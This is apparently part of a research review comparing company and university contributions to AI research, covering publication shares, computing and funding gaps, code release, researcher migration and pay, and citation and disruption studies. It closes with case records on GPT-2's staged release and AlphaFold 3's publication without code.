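If every paper with a company author counts towards the companies' share, that share rises as teams grow, even if nobody changes how they choose co-authors. This is because longer author lists are more likely to include somebody from a company. Fractional counting reduces this problem, but it gives five authors equal credit when one may have done nearly all the work. Funding acknowledgements, when authors include them, can reveal influence that authors' affiliations don't show.

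Most of these rules also require knowing where people work, which can be hard to determine. Doctoral students on summer internships and professors who also work for a company may list both the university and the company.

### What the counts show

At the leading AI conferences, 22% of papers had at least one company co-author in 2000, and 38% did in 2020. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026), which uses the Scopus publications database, gives a figure of more than 45% for AI papers at academic conferences. Companies' share of all AI papers should be lower, because leading conferences are selective and companies probably care more about appearing there than in minor journals.

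Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) looked at preprints instead. They collected every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, which had 12,520 papers for 2021 and 44,832 for 2025. They took author affiliations mainly from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to label each paper as academic, company-only, mixed or unknown. About a third were labeled unknown, so they checked 50 of these from each year by hand and assumed that the rest divided in the same proportions.

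| Share of cs.AI preprints | 2021, as labeled | 2025, as labeled | 2021, adjusted | 2025, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 42% | 41% | 64% | 64% |
| Company only | 6% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Mixed | 20% | 17% | 27% | 28% |
| Unknown | 32% | 37% | none | none |
| At least one company author | 26% | 22% | 36% | 36% |

The number of papers more than tripled, but the adjusted shares hardly moved. The companies' share depends heavily on how papers with both company and other authors are counted. In 2025 it was 9% if only papers written entirely by company authors count, 36% if one company author is enough, and about 23% if companies get half of each mixed paper.

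In a hand check of 100 papers, GPT-4o-mini had labeled 93 correctly. This error rate makes little difference to the academic share, but company-only papers are only about 6% of the total, so even a few mislabeled academic papers could badly distort the company-only count.

The unknown papers are a bigger problem. After adjustment, company-only papers appear to double from 1,592 in 2023 to 3,263 in 2024, while the labeled count rose by 56%. The extra growth comes from the hand-checked samples, which contained only three company-only papers for 2023 and seven for 2024. Because the samples are so small, the 36% for 2025 is also uncertain by about five points either way. These data are therefore not precise enough to show whether company participation in cs.AI has risen or fallen slightly since 2021.

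Maganur and Kejriwal also ask whether academic and company researchers write together as often as chance would predict. Their Normalized Collaboration Index (NCI) is a ratio for each month:

NCI = observed share of mixed papers ÷ expected share of mixed papers

The expected share imagines that chance fills every place on an author list. If a fraction p_A of all authors are academics and a fraction p_I work for companies, the probability that a paper with k authors includes both kinds is

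P(k) = 1 − [(1 − p_A)ᵏ + (1 − p_I)ᵏ − (1 − p_A − p_I)ᵏ]

The brackets contain the chance that a paper has no academic author and the chance that it has no company author. The last term corrects for papers with neither, which would otherwise be counted twice. Averaging P(k) over all the papers in a month gives the expected share. Maganur and Kejriwal calculate p_A and p_I only from authors whose type they know, so the two add up to 1 and the last term is zero.

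Judging by their figures, roughly 70% of these authors were academics and 30% worked for companies. If coauthors were drawn at random, a paper with five authors would be mixed with a probability of 1 − 0.3⁵ − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. In a typical month, only 15% to 25% of papers were mixed. The index showed no sustained rise and mostly stayed between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after they reassigned the unknown papers. They disregard December 2025, when they found only 12 mixed papers among more than 3,000, because that month's data were incomplete.

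An index below 1 is weaker evidence of a divide than it may seem, because people write mostly with their own colleagues and students. The researchers of two neighboring universities would also score far below 1 against this baseline. The lack of a trend is more informative, since the two groups did not move much closer together during five years of rapid growth. Maganur and Kejriwal suspect that unequal access to computing power keeps the groups apart, but they did not measure it.

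The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual collection of AI statistics, has the widest count. It covers about 258,000 English-language computer science publications on AI from 2024. Among those with known affiliations, academia produced 68.1%, government institutions 12.4%, companies 11.5% and nonprofits 4.6%. The company share was about a quarter in the United States and 18% in China. The worldwide company share is far below the 38% for leading conferences, as one would expect from a count that includes many ordinary journals.

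The counts also depend on how papers are categorized. Stanford HAI attributes six of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024 to industry, down from 19 two years earlier. Google alone appears on seven of the 100, so at least one of its papers must be counted outside "industry". Collaborations between companies and universities have their own category, so the fall from 19 to six could mean that companies wrote fewer highly cited papers, or that they wrote more of them with outside co-authors.

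### Many papers, few models

The AI Index also counts notable models, using a list that the research organization Epoch AI curates by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or attracting many citations. For 2025, the list has 87 models from companies, one from a university, five from collaborations between companies and universities, and two from other developers. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

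Universities can write most of the papers while companies build nearly all these models because there are far more papers than models. If each of the 87 company models on the list came with one paper, those papers would make up about 0.03% of a year's AI publications. The academic share of papers would therefore hardly change even if companies built every notable model.

Each paper also counts as one, regardless of the computing, money and labor behind it. DeepSeek's V4 report and *Search From the Start*, the modest pretraining experiment described earlier, count equally, although training the larger DeepSeek model took roughly 4,000 times as many calculations as the experiment's biggest run. A university department where forty students each do a small project will produce more papers than a company team of forty that spends a year on a single model.

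Universities also write many papers about models that companies built. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that other researchers could download and study. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, searched the NeurIPS proceedings for work on BERT and its close relatives. The number of such papers more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, when it reached 65, about 3% of the conference's papers. So when a company releases a model's weights, it can increase academic output as well as its own, and it influences what academics study.

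Lists of notable models are biased toward companies because some models qualify through wide use, which a company with millions of customers can achieve much more easily than a university. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore dropped models that qualified only because of wide use or a prominent deployment, and the academic decline was still steep.

### Computing and money

Besiroglu and colleagues started from about 650 notable models and called a model large-scale if its training compute put it in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories built around 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams of company researchers only built around 81% of the large-scale models. Developers released 23 models with more than a billion parameters that year. Companies alone built 16 of them, and universities alone built one.

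Academic researchers used far less computing than companies even when they had access to a supercomputer. ProtT5-XXL, a protein model, was the largest academic-led self-supervised model, meaning one that learns by predicting parts of its own data. Its developers trained it on machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with less than 1% of the computing used for the largest company model.

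The difference is much smaller in everyday research. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the hardware that teams reported in NeurIPS papers from 2021. Teams with company authors had hardware about five times as powerful as other teams' hardware, but only around 30% of company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team. These figures cover the hardware's top speed but not how long each team ran it, so the gap in computing used could be larger or smaller.

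Besiroglu and colleagues tested whether a lack of computing pushes academics out of certain topics, using about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest areas of machine learning. They counted words in abstracts that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU" and "billion", and compared their frequency with the share of papers by academic-only teams. A 10% rise in these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the academic-only share. In language modeling the fall was 2.76%. Over the period, the words became 17.8% more common in academic abstracts and 33% more common in company abstracts.

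The word list is imprecise. It also contains "size", "days", "memory" and "expensive", and an academic who proposes a method that needs less computing is quite likely to call existing methods "expensive". Besiroglu and colleagues report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to the list. But it is a correlation, and academics may have left these topics partly because companies were already covering them thoroughly, or because a small improvement in a crowded area matters less to a scientist than to a business.

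Spending is even more lopsided than hardware. In 2021 the US government's civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. These figures compare one government with a whole industry, and companies spend on products as well as research, but the gap would still be very large after adjusting for both. Private AI investment in the United States alone reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Some governments buy computers for academics to share, but Canada's national platform could meet only about 20% of the demand for GPUs in the years before 2023.

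These resources are a good predictor of who builds the largest models but a poor predictor of who writes the most papers. Spending on AI, most of it by companies, grew enormously between 2021 and 2025, but the companies' share of preprints barely changed in Maganur and Kejriwal's adjusted figures. Companies may have put the money into work they don't publish, or extra computing may mainly make each project bigger.

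### Who shares code

A paper with code is more useful to most readers than one without, but a plain count of papers treats them the same. Besiroglu and colleagues sampled 565 NeurIPS papers and found 94 that presented a new machine learning model. Researchers had released the code for 69 of these, or 73%.

They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of releasing code change with the fraction of company authors, allowing for the year and the number of authors. The odds are the probability that a team releases code divided by the probability that it doesn't. All-academic teams released code 81.4% of the time, or odds of about 4.4 to 1. The odds for an all-company team were 21.9% as high, or a little under 1 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 49%.

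The drop from 81% to 49% is 32 percentage points, or about 40% in relative terms. Besiroglu and colleagues understate it at one point when they describe companies as "about 32% less likely" to release code.

The sample is small for this purpose, though. Given the reported standard error, the release rate for all-company teams could be anywhere from roughly 19% to 80%, and at the upper end companies would hardly differ from universities. The estimate for all-company teams also depends on relatively few examples, because the average paper had only 27% company authors. A lower release rate for companies is believable, given what they gain from secrecy, but the estimated 32-point gap is imprecise.

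Code sharing became more common at NeurIPS over the years sampled, but it has become less common among notable models. By 2023 most notable models came without their training code, and in 2025 Stanford HAI counted 80 out of 95 without it. Both trends are possible because conference papers mostly describe small models from teams that want others to build on their work.

### Pay and moves

Companies also compete with universities for the people who write papers. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) follows 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking publication records to the US Census Bureau's data on employers and employees. The census data are a strength because they don't rely on people reporting their own salaries to a survey. The study covers only the United States and finds AI researchers through their publications, so it misses engineers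 who never publish.

According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The summary also reports that average academic salaries fell after adjusting for inflation. Pay for the best-paid 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year (in 2015 dollars), while pay for the best-paid 1% in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Akcigit and colleagues put the gap at $1.5 million a year, five times what it was in 2001.

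The top 1% is a few hundred people at most, so these sums are a poor guide to what an ordinary researcher could earn by leaving. Still, researchers who moved permanently to industry earned on average 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia. Most of the growth in moves came from young researchers joining firms with at least 1,000 employees and at least 20 years in business. Academics also began to earn more of their income from second jobs, which makes it harder to tell university papers from company papers.

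Miserocchi and colleagues reached similar conclusions by a different method. They matched about 150,000 people who published at 89 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2023 to their profiles on a professional networking site. About 61% of those who finished a PhD in 2005 were working in academia three years later, compared with 47% of those who finished in 2020. The share on the tenure track, the usual path to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%, and the share at six large technology firms rose from 5% to 11%.

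The six companies are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. Someone who left a university for OpenAI or Anthropic counts as working elsewhere in industry, so the study probably understates how strongly the leading AI companies attract researchers. It also covers China poorly. Chinese institutions produce more AI publications than those of any other country, but China accounts for no more than 6% of the matched researchers.

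Companies seem to use publications to choose whom to hire. Miserocchi and colleagues tested this with about 18,000 people who first submitted to the ICLR conference between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, so they could compare accepted and rejected authors with similar referee ratings, education and job histories. Among people not already working at one of six large firms, acceptance raised the chance of working at one by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was strongest for students and postdocs. Among students, acceptance helped men get jobs at the large firms and women get tenure-track jobs.

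This is better evidence than a simple correlation, because whether a borderline paper is accepted depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS had some submissions reviewed twice in 2014, the second review rejected 60% of the papers the first had accepted. Still, two papers with identical ratings may differ in ways that both the conference and a recruiter would notice, and matching papers by rating can't remove those differences.

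If the result is right, companies benefit from academic openness even if they copy no methods, because they can use public papers to decide whom to hire. A company that publishes nothing can still do this as long as universities and students keep writing papers.

Companies recruit most heavily from the best young researchers. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, a commentary on Schneier on Security, cites a 2025 model based on nearly seven million papers. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. That ratio compares two extremes, and the veterans may hardly ever move, so it may make departures seem more common than they are.

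The trend may also have slowed. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and Stanford HAI reports that the additional graduates took jobs in academia. Two years of data from two countries can't show whether this will last, and both career studies rely mostly on data from earlier years.

### What people publish after they move

Both studies find that researchers publish much less once they join a company. In the census data, people who left academia for good wrote 65% fewer papers a year and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who joined the six large firms with others who took tenure-track jobs. Five years after the move, the output of those who joined the firms had fallen by about 57% relative to the tenure-track group, with AI papers down 46% and other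 computer science papers down 65%. The agreement is reassuring because the studies use different sources, one government records and the other self-written online profiles.

It is harder to say why output falls. A company may forbid publication, but a researcher may also become a manager or work on products that would never have led to a paper. At least some of the research seems to continue, because researchers in the census data who moved filed 530% more patents a year. The increase is from a very low base, since they were only 6 percentage points more likely to patent at all. A patent also reveals some of what the company did while limiting who may use it.

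Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 more AI papers and 1,978 more papers in other areas of computer science would be published each year if researchers did not choose the large firms over universities. They warn that these estimates could be too high or too low. Researchers who hope for a company job may publish unusually many papers before they move, which would make the later fall look larger than it is. But those who moved had been increasing their output faster than their peers, and the true loss is larger if they would have continued to do so at a university. Universities can also fill the vacant jobs with other researchers, whose papers would offset some of the loss.

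A loss of a thousand papers is small compared with the 44,832 cs.AI preprints of 2025, so anyone counting papers would think little had happened. Who wrote them probably matters more than how many there were, because companies strongly prefer productive young researchers. Researchers who moved to companies were 10 percentage points less likely to produce any publicly cited work, but they wrote more AI papers that ranked in the top tenth by citations. They wrote fewer highly cited papers in the rest of computer science.

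## Citation studies: whether company papers have more influence

Company papers get more citations on average than university papers, according to studies of whole conferences and databases. A citation is an entry in a later paper's reference list, and researchers usually count citations to estimate how much others have used a piece of work. Most of the gap seems to come from whom companies hire, though its size depends on how a study defines a company paper and whether it reports averages or medians.

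### Papers that thank a company

Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, sorted papers by funder rather than by the authors' employer. They used the Scopus database to collect funders' names from the acknowledgements of papers at ten leading AI conferences. NeurIPS is missing because they could not match it in Scopus. One person classified the 4,206 most common funders by hand, and software compared the rest with the resulting list of companies. Although the title refers to Big Tech, they counted any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit as a company.

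Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. By comparison, 38% of papers at leading conferences had a company co-author in 2020. One likely reason for the gap is that company employees seldom acknowledge their employer as a funder. A paper from a company laboratory may therefore count as unfunded, while a university paper that lists a Google grant counts as company-funded. The figures probably describe university research with company money at least as much as research inside companies.

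Gnewuch and colleagues suspect that the fall after 2020 happened because companies were moving from conferences to preprints and their own websites, as with Meta's language model LLaMA and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern without using acknowledgements, by reading authors' employers directly from the PDFs of 20,549 papers at two of the ten conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. The share of papers that companies and universities wrote together rose from 2018, peaked around 2020 or 2021, and then fell, so the decline is probably real, at least at these conferences. It is less certain where the missing papers went. Maganur and Kejriwal's preprint counts show no clear fall in company participation after 2021, which fits a move to arXiv, but the counts are too imprecise to confirm one.

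For papers from 2018 to 2022, Gnewuch and colleagues compared citations across three groups:

| Funding named in the paper | Papers | h5-index | h5-index as a share of papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 570 | 12% | 86 | 304 |
| Other funder | 25,190 | 893 | 4% | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 380 | 2% | 10 | 49 |

Their main result is that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Each percentage is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers from the five years have at least *h* citations each. Of the 4,801 company-funded papers, 570 (12%) had at least 570 citations each.

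This is a poor way to compare groups of different sizes. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as "high impact", while a paper with other funding needed 893. The index also grows more slowly than the group. Ten papers with 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 citation have an h-index of 5, or 50% of the papers. Adding ten more papers with the same citation counts raises the index only to 7, or 35% of the papers, although the larger group is just as successful. Company-funded papers are the smallest group by far, so the method favors them.

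The medians don't have this problem, and they show a smaller but still large difference, with the median company-funded paper cited about twice as often as the median paper with other funding. This comparison doesn't adjust for subfield or year of publication, and a paper from 2018 had four more years to collect citations than one from 2022. Gnewuch and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, which they interpret as explaining 13.3% of the variation in citations. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%, so funding type helps very little in predicting how many citations a paper will get.

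### Whom company-funded papers cite

More papers attract more citations in total, so Gnewuch and colleagues devised a citation preference ratio to allow for the size of each group:

citation preference ratio = citations the group received ÷ citations expected from its share of papers

The citation ratio is a group's share of citations divided by its share of papers. If company-funded papers were 10% of all papers and received 15% of citations, their ratio would be 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no preference. For citations from papers at the leading conferences, the ratio for company-funded work passed 1 in 2021 and continued to rise. Unfunded papers had a higher ratio than company-funded ones until 2022, though the unfunded ratio had been falling since 2019. The high ratio for unfunded papers is surprising because the median unfunded paper in the table has only ten citations. It is probably high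 because the ratio also covers citations to older papers and papers from other venues, for which Scopus may have no record of a funder.

Gnewuch and colleagues also describe company-funded research as increasingly insular, but their evidence is weak. The share of references going to company-funded papers was 2 percentage points higher in company-funded papers than the average across all three groups. However, every group favored its own papers, and the company-funded group did so the least. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of references to company-funded work rose by 41% in company-funded papers and by 44% in papers with other funding, so researchers in general were citing it more.

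Sorting papers by employer gives a different result. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, found that company-only teams disproportionately cite other company teams, which they call an "industry bubble", and that academic teams do this less. Both results could be right, since a university group with a Google grant probably reads and cites much as other university groups do, while Google's own staff may follow their colleagues' work more closely. Any bubble may also be shrinking, at least in language processing. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, studied that field's papers from 2000 to 2022 and concluded that the flow of knowledge between universities and companies had become more balanced.

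The recency bias that Gnewuch and colleagues name in their title is real but tiny. Works cited by company-funded papers were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for those cited by papers with other funding and just over five for those cited by unfunded papers, a range of about three months. Differences in subject could easily explain this gap, since language processing and computer vision, both fast-moving fields, account for 58% of company-funded papers.

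### A few very successful papers

*Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) classified both journal and conference papers by their authors' employers. Its sample has about 72,000 university papers, 3,800 mixed papers and 1,500 company-only papers, all published since 2012. Company-only papers averaged 83.6 citations, mixed papers 70 and university papers about 17.

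Much of this gap comes from a few companies. The company average falls to 41.3 without Google and to 24.3 without the three companies that published the most, so the rest of the industry is only moderately ahead of the universities. Individual papers also contribute to the gap, such as Google's BERT paper, which had more than 15,000 citations in these data.

Färber and Tampakis also looked separately at five major AI conferences, where company papers averaged 80 citations and university papers averaged 24. The median was five for both, and companies had the higher average because they produced more of the rare papers that thousands of others cite. Papers by companies and universities together had a median of eight, so collaboration was associated with more citations even for typical papers.

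Companies do not have this lead in electrical engineering, where Färber and Tampakis found a median of two citations for both company and university papers, and a slightly higher average for university papers. The gap must therefore come partly from something about AI or the companies that work on it.

The study measured online attention with a score from the firm Altmetric. The score adds up mentions in news articles, blogs, policy documents and social media, and gives a news article more weight than a tweet. Company papers averaged 28.6 and university papers 12, but the median for both was 3. Only 294 company papers had a score, and one of them scored 3,051. Without that paper, the company average would fall to about 18 and the gap would shrink by more than half. Companies also have press offices and well-known names, so a high score may partly reflect publicity.

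Among company papers, 11% were in the top fifth for both citations and online attention, compared with 6% of university papers. This result is firmer because one extreme paper can't distort it much, although the sample is still small.

### Do company papers make earlier work obsolete?

A paper can get many citations because it changes a field's direction or because it adds something useful to what everyone is already doing. The disruption index is meant to separate these cases based on what else the citing papers cite. A paper has arguably replaced the works it was based on if later researchers cite it without them, and has built on them if later researchers cite both.

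disruption index = (*A* − *B*) ÷ (*A* + *B* + *C*)

Here *A* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *C* is the number that cite only its references. If *A* is 60, *B* is 30 and *C* is 10, the index is (60 − 30) ÷ 100, or 0.30. The index ranges from −1, when every later paper cites both, to 1, when every later paper cites the paper but none of its references.

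The result depends heavily on *C*, which has little to do with the paper. Suppose the same paper had also cited a famous textbook, and this raised the number of later papers citing only the paper's references from 10 to 400. The index would fall to 30 ÷ 490, or about 0.06, even though researchers had used the paper in the same way.

Other researchers have cited Liang and colleagues as evidence that company teams are more disruptive. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, credit them with showing that company teams deliver "disruptive innovations". Liang and colleagues do report that the average disruption index of company papers was 42% higher than that of academic papers, but this comparison is unadjusted. Their statistical models, which adjust for team size, seniority, earlier citation success, year and subfield, cover only citations and novelty, so they do not test whether the difference in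 disruption would remain after the same adjustments.

The raw result is also less certain than it looks. Liang and colleagues give a test statistic of 2.75 and a p-value below 0.001, but with a sample this large, a statistic of 2.75 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006, which is still significant by the usual standard but much weaker evidence. The index can also be negative and often averages close to zero, so a relative difference of 42% may be very small in absolute terms.

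Two students at the University of Hong Kong got the opposite result in a final-year project. Chow and Poon, in *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a 2026 post on the university library's blog, examined 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021 in the OpenAlex database. They estimated each group's chance of being in the top tenth for its year:

| | Academic | Mixed | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
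| Top tenth by citations in five years | 9.4% | 15.4% | 19.3% |
| Top tenth by disruption index | 10.3% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Company papers were about twice as likely as academic papers to be among the most cited, but about a quarter less likely to be among the most disruptive.

Different samples could explain the disagreement. Liang and colleagues studied papers from about fifty selected conferences between 1995 and 2020, while Chow and Poon included journals and preprints of any quality. Missing data could also explain it. Large databases sometimes lack a paper's reference list, and such a paper gets a perfect disruption score as soon as anyone cites it, because the database lists no references that the citing paper could share. If this happens more often to obscure academic papers than to well-known company papers, it would push academic papers into the top tenth even if they weren't more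 disruptive. Chow and Poon's post doesn't mention a check for this.

The adjustments differ as well. Chow and Poon's percentages are adjusted, but the post doesn't list the factors. If company papers have larger teams or cluster in certain subfields, adjusting for those differences could turn a raw lead into a deficit.

The same data could produce both results, because Liang and colleagues compared averages while Chow and Poon counted the highest-scoring papers. For example, if one academic paper had an index of 0.5 and nine had −0.05, while ten company papers all had 0.02, the company papers would have the higher average (0.02 against 0.005), but the most disruptive paper would be academic. Nobody has yet applied both methods to one sample. Chow and Poon have archived their processed data, so someone could repeat their analysis for only the conferences that Liang and colleagues studied.

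The student study deserves some weight because it is large, attempts an adjustment and makes its data available. But it is an undergraduate project, and missing references could explain its gap in disruption, which is only 2.5 percentage points. It casts doubt on the claim that company teams are more disruptive, but doesn't establish that academic teams are. The two studies agree on citations. In Liang and colleagues' data, company papers from 2015 were 74% more likely than academic ones to be in the most-cited tenth five years later. In their full model, company papers received roughly 20% more citations than academic ones, if they used natural logarithms.

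Liang and colleagues have better evidence for another academic strength, novelty. They measured it by whether a paper's references combine journals or conferences that rarely appear together. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper, and academic teams still scored higher after the adjustments. One high-scoring paper used Bayesian statistics and neural networks to read chest X-rays. Papers that combine distant fields score higher, and universities with medical schools and physics departments can produce them more easily than a software company can. A paper with a completely new idea but conventional references would score low.

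### The same researchers in two jobs

Färber and Tampakis suggest three reasons why company papers get more citations. Companies may hire the best researchers, have more computing power, or own data that no one else can use. The first would mean that the same people would have written highly cited papers anywhere, while the other two would mean that working with a company improves the research itself.

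In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) tried to separate these explanations. At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations in their first five years, compared with 38 for papers without it. Yue then identified 3,965 researchers who listed both a university and a company as employers on the same paper, and compared the papers that each researcher wrote in the same year as part of different teams.

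Joelle Pineau, for example, was a professor at McGill University who also led research at Facebook. In 2018 she published work on reinforcement learning with colleagues from industry. That year she also published papers with university co-authors, including ones on cancer treatment in mice and a smart wheelchair. Her university papers serve as the control group for her company papers. She wrote them all in the same year, so her talent, fame and general interests can't explain a difference in citations between them.

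Yue measured company involvement as the share of a paper's author affiliations that were companies, and controlled for the university and for the co-authors' experience and earlier citations. Yue usually measured citations relative to the average for the paper's field and year, so that a field's popularity wouldn't be mistaken for a company advantage.

Restricting the comparison to these researchers reduced the raw gap from 202% to 71%. With all the controls, company involvement was associated with 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the statistical model. On a base of 38 citations, that would mean about 43 to 55, well below 115. This comparison is rough because the two samples differ, but it supports Yue's conclusion that most of the original gap arises because companies attract researchers whose work is already highly cited.

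Yue attributes the remaining 12% to 44% mainly to company resources, such as computing, data and engineers. Companies also constrain researchers by steering them towards commercially useful topics. When they worked with a company team, the same researchers were 53% less likely to publish in medicine and 74% less likely to publish in biochemistry. Yue argues that the resources outweighed these constraints. If a scientifically important problem is also valuable to the company, the researcher gets the resources without giving anything up, so the benefit should be largest among the most successful papers. Company involvement did raise citations more near the top of the distribution (about 16%) than near the bottom (about 7%), and it made a paper 54% more likely to rank in the top 5%.

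Companies with more resources also had a larger effect, but Yue measured resources by how much other research a company published that year and had no data on its computers or datasets. Companies that publish a lot are famous, and their many researchers can cite one another. A well-known name on a paper could therefore produce the same pattern even if the research were no better. More than 20 companies contributed to the effect, including Tencent and Baidu, so it was not limited to Google.

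Researchers may also take their most promising ideas to the company. Yue replies that they would do this mainly because the company's resources make those ideas more valuable, so resources would still be the cause. Yue also repeated the analysis using only papers written with at least one earlier collaborator, since a researcher is less likely to have chosen such a team for a particular idea. The estimate fell slightly, from 12.5% to 10.8%.

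Selective publication is harder to rule out. Yue considers it unlikely to matter because companies block papers for business reasons, which may be unrelated to scientific quality. But university teams have more reason to publish modest results that company teams might never write up. That would raise the company average even if better resources made no difference.

Yue calls the estimate of 12% to 44% a conditional correlation, but argues that the further tests point strongly to a causal effect. Yue also describes the study as the first large one in any field to show that company involvement directly benefits science. That claim is stronger than the evidence, because reputation and selective publication could produce much of the same pattern. Another bias probably lowers the estimate, because ideas and skills from the company can also improve a researcher's university papers. Researchers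 with two employers are mostly senior and successful, so a doctoral student might gain more or less from company resources. Resources or reputation probably explain a modest part of the citation gap, but the data can't separate their effects.

### Influence that leaves no citation

All these studies measure how papers affect other papers. They miss much of the influence of company research, and some of the influence of academic research, because companies turn many ideas into products without writing about them. If engineers at OpenAI or Google use a method from a university paper in a closed model, the paper's authors may never find out. The same can happen when one company uses another's research. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes so little about training that outsiders can't tell which published methods went into it.

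Gnewuch and colleagues point out that many papers cite the one that introduced PyTorch, the machine learning library that Meta created. Those citations show that researchers used the software, which is a form of influence, but hardly any of them mean that the researcher learned a scientific idea from the paper. Programmers who build products with PyTorch usually publish nothing, so their use doesn't show up in citation counts. For papers that introduce tools, citation counts can therefore overstate a company's scientific influence and understate its practical influence.

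Citation studies limited to conferences and journals can miss even a famous paper. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google posted a preprint on distillation. According to Yue, a conference rejected it and it was never formally published, yet it had more than 14,000 citations by May 2023. Counting those citations also can't show how much of the preprint's influence belongs to each institution. The basic idea came from Cornell University nearly ten years earlier, and Google's data and computers helped Hinton's team extend it to neural networks and show that it worked at scale.

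A method that a company keeps secret gets no citations, however many people use the resulting model. It can still spread when employees change jobs or when rivals see from a product that something is possible. Secret methods have probably become more important since the period these studies cover. Yue's citation results cover papers from before 2018, and Gnewuch and colleagues studied papers through 2022, the year before OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4. If companies now publish their less valuable work and keep their best methods secret, their citations could fall while their influence on the field keeps growing.

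## Case records: company publication rules and decisions

Most evidence about the research that companies withhold comes from records of individual decisions, such as company announcements, written policies and what staff tell journalists. Unlike a count of papers, these records include the company's stated reason and what happened next. But reporters and scholars mostly write about decisions that caused controversy, and rarely about routine approvals and rejections, so the records can't show how common a practice is.

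### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper on the method and the weights of a small version, but withheld the full model, the training code and the eight million web pages used for training. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and released larger versions over the next nine months.

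| Month in 2019 | Largest version available | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | no figure |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of several groups that studied the model with OpenAI before the full release. Respondents rated the full model's text only slightly more convincing than text from the version available in August. Another group, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own cause. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

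In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model the same size as OpenAI's. They worked from OpenAI's paper, rebuilt its collection of web pages and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The public therefore had a comparable model six months after the announcement, and OpenAI gained little by keeping its own version private until November. There was nothing to repair in those six months, which would have been plenty of time to fix a software flaw. The detector was the best defense anyone had.

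By November 2019 OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused. The delayed release may have helped prevent misuse, or GPT-2 may have written too badly to be useful for fraud, and we can't tell which from a single case. After announcing its next model, GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI sold access to it and never released the weights.

### AlphaFold 3 in Nature

DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, when the paper appeared in Nature in 2021. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, published it in Nature in May 2024 without the code or the weights. Readers got a description, pseudocode (an outline of a program's steps that a computer can't run) and a free website. Scientists could use the site to request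 a limited number of predictions a day for noncommercial work, but it handled only a short list of small molecules. DeepMind said it wanted to give scientists access without harming Isomorphic's business.

Nature normally requires authors to make their code available, but it published Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 paper without the code. More than 1,000 people signed an open letter protesting that neither reviewers nor readers could test the paper's claims properly. The journal's editors cited biosecurity in their reply, and said that companies pay for most of the world's research and that they wanted those companies to submit their work to peer review.

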